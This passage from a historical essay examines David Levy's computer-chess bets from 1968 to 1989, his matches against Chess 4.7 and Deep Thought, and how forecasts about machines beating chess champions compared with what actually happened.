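| Ratings before the match | 480 | 2030 | 4.7 |
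| Result without game 4 (3½ from 4) | 338 | 2172 | 4.4 |
| Levy's minimum estimate in 2005 | 200 | 2310 | 3.8 |
| Result of all five games | 147 | 2363 | 3.5 |

If the rating gap was 480 points, Levy would score 3½ or less in only three or four matches out of a hundred, depending on how often games were drawn. So the program was probably stronger than its rating. Five games are too few to tell how much stronger, since changing one result would move the estimate by well over 100 points.

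Leaving out game 4 favors Levy because it was his only loss. The Christian Science Monitor dismissed his explanation that he had been experimenting with the remark "That's what they all say". But his choice of opening supports his explanation. After two easy wins with quiet chess, he needed only a draw to win the bet, yet he played a gambit that he thought unsound. The loss shows more about the program's strength in sharp positions than about its overall strength.

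Levy said in 2005 that the program was at least 200 points weaker than he was, and probably more. He thought he could have won by 3½ to ½ if he had avoided risks in game 4, and that the program had no chance as long as he was careful. This last claim is hard to accept, because he played carefully in the first game and still reached a position he would have resigned against a master. He was less dismissive soon after the match, when he wrote in his column that it had been far more difficult than he had dreamed possible when he made the bet.

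BYTE instead emphasized the program's win. Its headline was about a computer beating a chess master, and it presented game 4 as the first win by a program over a master at tournament level, 29 years after Shannon's paper. Douglas had helped run the computer's side of the match and had reason to stress the win. It was a real achievement, since Levy was trying to win and had normal time to think. But the near-win in game 1 is better evidence of the program's strength, because in that game Levy had not set out to give it the kind of position it played best.

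Levy played another sharp game against the program, now Chess 4.8, in a Hamburg television studio on February 7, 1979. In notes printed in Friedel's *Computer chess history* (2017), Levy admits that his King's Gambit had left him hopelessly lost by move 17, but he drew after 89 moves.

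## How the forecasts compared with events

Levy's win in Toronto proved McCarthy and Michie's 1968 forecast wrong. Other people had made bolder forecasts about computer chess, and Levy himself had made several that went well beyond his bet.

### The claims

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of artificial intelligence, made the best-known early forecast. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), an address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. The first was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". The others concerned mathematics, music and psychology. Simon admitted that the best programs of the day played only rudimentary chess, but he expected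 research to advance quickly.

The ten-year forecast that a computer would become world champion expired nine months before the party in Edinburgh where Levy made his bet. McCarthy then allowed another ten years for the easier task of beating Levy, who was champion of Scotland. Papert, who joined the bet about a year later, would have accepted five.

*Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, a reply in the same journal, offered forecasters a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." Levy made several negative predictions in 1973. He wrote that he would clearly win his bet in 1978, and would still win if it ran for another ten years. He was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century. He thought an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction.

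Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor at Indiana University and a strong master, was even more scornful in 1976. He wrote that a current program could win a game against a master only if the master made a once-in-a-year blunder, "perhaps in a drunken stupor while playing 50 games simultaneously". He was judging the programs of the day more than forecasting, but his remark implied that they were nowhere near beating Levy.

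By July 1978, a few weeks before the match, Levy had changed his mind. In Runkel's article, which Friedel translated, he would make a new bet for only two years, or three at most. He thought programs might beat the world champion in ten years, once good chess strategists could program computers. He also expected that in perhaps five years shops would sell chess computers about as strong as Chess 4.6.

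### Payment and the later wagers

Levy collected £1,000 of the £1,250. So many people asked him whether everyone had paid that he answered in a letter in the February 1979 newsletter of the International Computer Chess Association. In the letter, which the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, he wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, but that Kozdrowicki had not paid despite several telephone calls and letters. Levy gave no reason for the refusal.

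Dan McCracken, who wrote popular textbooks on the programming language Fortran, soon suggested that Levy wouldn't dare to repeat his bet. Levy replied that he could hold off the computers for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it in 1979, probably early in the year. This was a longer period than he had been willing to risk in July 1978, so the match seems to have restored some of his confidence.

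The McCracken bet ended in 1984 with a match against Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer and had won the computer world championship the year before. Levy prepared with Danny Kopec, another International Master, and won easily. He remembered the score as 4–0, though the Cray Blitz team may have forfeited one game because of a hardware problem. He made no more bets because he could see the programs catching up. Levy reported in *The intelligent gamer* (1984) that Belle had reached a rating of 2203 in September 1983, which made it the first program to rank as a US master.

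Levy offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. In the Computer History Museum's oral history, he said the offer came after the Cray Blitz match. He probably misremembered the order, because his 1980 book with Newborn already mentions the offer. If so, the Cray Blitz team was playing for the prize as well as for McCracken's money.

Nobody else made a serious attempt until a team at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, a machine with special circuits for chess. In 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen of Denmark, in an ordinary tournament game. Michie arranged a match between Deep Thought and Levy.

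Michie now thought that Levy's method might still work, even against a program searching more than 700,000 positions a second (quoted in Keene, 1989, *Computer slayer*). His evidence was one informal test. Dominic Lawson, a former county player whose rating Michie estimated at about 2250, spent about an hour learning the method from Levy and then played Deep Thought in a 30-minute game. Lawson got the program into serious trouble before he ran short of time and lost.

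Levy and Deep Thought played four games in London on December 12 and 13, 1989. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*, the bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favoured Levy. Levy later said he had predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. He got a good position in the first game but could not keep it, and he lost the third in 22 moves. Deep Thought won the $5,000.

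The world champion, Garry Kasparov, was still much stronger, and won both games of a match against Deep Thought in 1989. IBM then took up the project and developed Deep Blue, which played Kasparov in 1996. Before that match Levy told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win all six games if he wanted to, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

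### The score

| Made in | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world champion by 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | A program will beat Levy by August 1978 | Deep Thought beat him in December 1989, 11 years late |
| About 1969 | Papert | The same, within five years | About 15 years late |
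| 1973 | Levy | He would still win a bet extended to 1988 | Right |
| 1973 | Levy | No program will be an International Master before 2000 | Deep Thought had the strength by 1988 |
| 1973 | Levy | A machine champion is science fiction | Wrong by 1997 |
| 1976 | Hearst | A program can beat a master only through a freak blunder | Chess 4.7 beat Levy in 1978 |
| July 1978 | Levy | He would bet on two or three more years | No program beat him in a match for 11 |
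| July 1978 | Levy | A program might beat the world champion by 1988 | It took until 1997 |

Simon and Newell's clause about the rules turned out to be sensible, because Deep Blue beat the champion without ever holding the title. Simon later defended the forecast. In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, wrote to ask him where it had appeared. In their exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position. He referred Rapaport to the original article for the reasons. Whatever the merits of the other three, it is hard to see how the chess prediction can count as a success, since it took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

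Levy's claim about the International Master title is literally true, since the international chess federation did not award its titles to programs. But he clearly meant playing strength, and he was wrong about that. The title requires an international rating of 2400, and Deep Thought reached about that level in 1988, 12 years before Levy's date, with an American rating of 2551.

Hearst's remark was doubtful even when he made it. Levy put the best programs of 1974 at just above 1600. The rating formula predicts that a 1600 player will score about 3% of the points against a 2200 master, or roughly one point every 33 games. A win would therefore be rare, but the master would not have to be drunk. Two years later Levy lost game 4 in Toronto after choosing an unsound opening, without making the kind of blunder Hearst described. The program's win in Browne's simultaneous exhibition was closer to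 what Hearst had described.

Levy's forecast about shops was more accurate. By 1982, microcomputer programs were about as strong as mainframe programs had been five years earlier, in the period of Chess 4.6.

At the North American computer championship in 1982, several people guessed when a program would become world champion. Newborn said it could happen within five years, and Michael Valvo, the tournament director, said ten. Kathe and Dan Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, said 15, which was exactly right. Thompson, one of Belle's builders, said more than 20. The most common answer was around 2000, and others said never. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts at a conference two years later could not agree whether it would ever happen. Later forecasts were not always more accurate. Keene reports that by early 1989 Berliner was predicting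 it within four years, but it took eight.

Conversable Economist suggests that the people with the most expertise may be so excited by a field's advances that they understate its difficulties. That fits Simon, Newell, McCarthy and Papert. Levy and Hearst, who knew a great deal about chess, overstated the difficulties. But not all the computer experts were too optimistic. Thompson had built the best chess machine in the world and was still too pessimistic.

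### Where the reasoning went wrong

Levy justified his 1973 forecasts by saying that there had been little conceptual progress in more than 20 years. This was a fair description. Berliner also saw almost no gain in the programs' strength between 1968 and 1973, and took this as a sign that the usual design was close to its limits.

That same year Slate and Atkin switched to full-width search, which improved with every faster computer. Chess 4.7 examined 3,600 positions a second in 1978. Deep Thought examined 700,000, nearly 200 times as many, and Deep Blue 200 million, about 56,000 times as many. If each extra ply takes four times the work, as Newborn estimated, Deep Thought's speed would let it search nearly four ply deeper than Chess 4.7, and Deep Blue's nearly eight. Levy's mistake was to assume that the programs could not become much stronger without new ideas.

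He saw this himself soon after the match. In the 1979 *Omni* interview that Afflictor excerpts, he was "absolutely sure" that a computer would become world champion. He expected computers to be perhaps 100,000 or a million times faster within a decade, and the best players to lose to "sheer force of computer power". He was right about the cause but expected the speedup much too soon. Deep Blue came 18 years after the interview, and its speedup was about half his lower figure.

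Speed explains only part of the programs' improvement. Deep Thought's team added 30 new terms to its evaluation function before the match with Levy. The transposition table and iterative deepening were also real ideas, though they did not resemble human thought. In 2005 Levy gave most of the credit to the annual tournaments, where programmers talked during the games and learned their rivals' methods. The Spracklens attributed 90% of the improvement up to 1982 to speed and only 10% to better evaluation. Their estimate fits the later history better than Levy's explanation does, though good programming was needed to turn the speed into deeper searches.

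Simon and Newell had expected programs to succeed by imitating the rules of thumb that people use, and believed they already had the elements of a theory of how to do it. Levy made a similar assumption but drew the opposite conclusion, because he could see that nobody had made this work for chess. None of them expected a program to reach the top while playing so little like a person.

### McCarthy's reply

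McCarthy sent a friendly letter with his cheque. As Levy recalled it in 2005, McCarthy wrote that he did not mind losing, because he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program. He was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force.

The letter was gracious, but it does not excuse McCarthy's forecast. In Levy's account, McCarthy had predicted that a program would be able to beat Levy, without specifying how, so brute force could only help McCarthy's side of the bet. Slate and Atkin's programs troubled Levy only after they gave up selective search. If programmers had kept to the methods McCarthy preferred, Levy would probably have won more easily.

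Adding the word "intelligent" also makes the prediction harder to fulfil. Deep Thought relied on brute force too, so on the stricter reading even the 1989 match would not count, and McCarthy would have been wrong by more than 11 years.

The letter explains that McCarthy had cared about chess as a way to study intelligence. He developed his complaint about computer chess in *AI as Sport*, a review for *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory (McCarthy, 1997). He recalled that the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated from 1910 on breeding flies for racing, which would mainly have produced "very fast fruit flies".

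McCarthy named human abilities that chess programmers had neglected. People consider only a few promising moves. They can divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part before considering how the parts interact. He asked readers to imagine chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He argued that people would play almost as well as before, but that programs of the current type could not search deeply because there would be too many moves.

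McCarthy conceded that the programs improved when they stopped discarding moves, so the programmers had chosen correctly for winning games. He objected that winning had become the wrong goal, and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move with every program on the same design of computer. If the 1968 bet had included such a limit, it would have tested what he actually believed.

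Michie's 1989 judgement of brute force was close to McCarthy's. He wrote of the programs' "threadbare positional sense" and lack of long-range strategy, and thought a careful opponent could expose both. Deep Thought's four wins that December suggest that enough search depth could make up for these weaknesses, at least against an out-of-practice International Master.

### One player as a yardstick

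A bet on a single player gives a forecast a date and a simple test. Here the test was whether Chess 4.7 had beaten Levy, which could be settled without deciding whether the program understood chess. The test's weakness is that the player also changes over time.

Levy became a specialist in playing against computers. Michie thought his style for these games was ineffective against human masters, and Levy trained in it again before the Cray Blitz match. This specialization tended to delay the day when a program would beat him, but his retirement from competition against people in 1978 tended to bring it forward.

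Levy's lack of practice probably contributed to his 4–0 loss to Deep Thought in 1989. Deep Thought's rating of 2551 was only 41 points above Levy's estimate of his own rating in 1978. A player with that advantage would be expected to score about 2.2 points in four games and has less than a one in ten chance of winning all four. Deep Thought may have improved after 1988, and Levy said it was stronger than he had been at his best, but he also admitted he was rusty.

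Even Levy's estimates of Chess 4.7's strength were unreliable. In 1984 he put its rating at around 1850, which would make him 660 points stronger. With that advantage, his expected score in Toronto would have been 4.9 out of five, but he scored 3½. In 2005 he said only that the gap had been at least 200 points.

Levy told *Omni* that publicity about the bet had probably made people want to write the program that would beat him, so the bet may have helped bring about such a program sooner.

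Levy played no challenge match for a prize or a bet between facing Cray Blitz in 1984 and Deep Thought in 1989, so a program may have become good enough to beat him at any time in those years. The ratings suggest that this happened near the end of the period. Belle was still 300 points below Levy's old rating in 1983, and Deep Thought passed it in 1988. On that evidence, the program McCarthy predicted arrived about ten years late, although it did not beat Levy until the following year.
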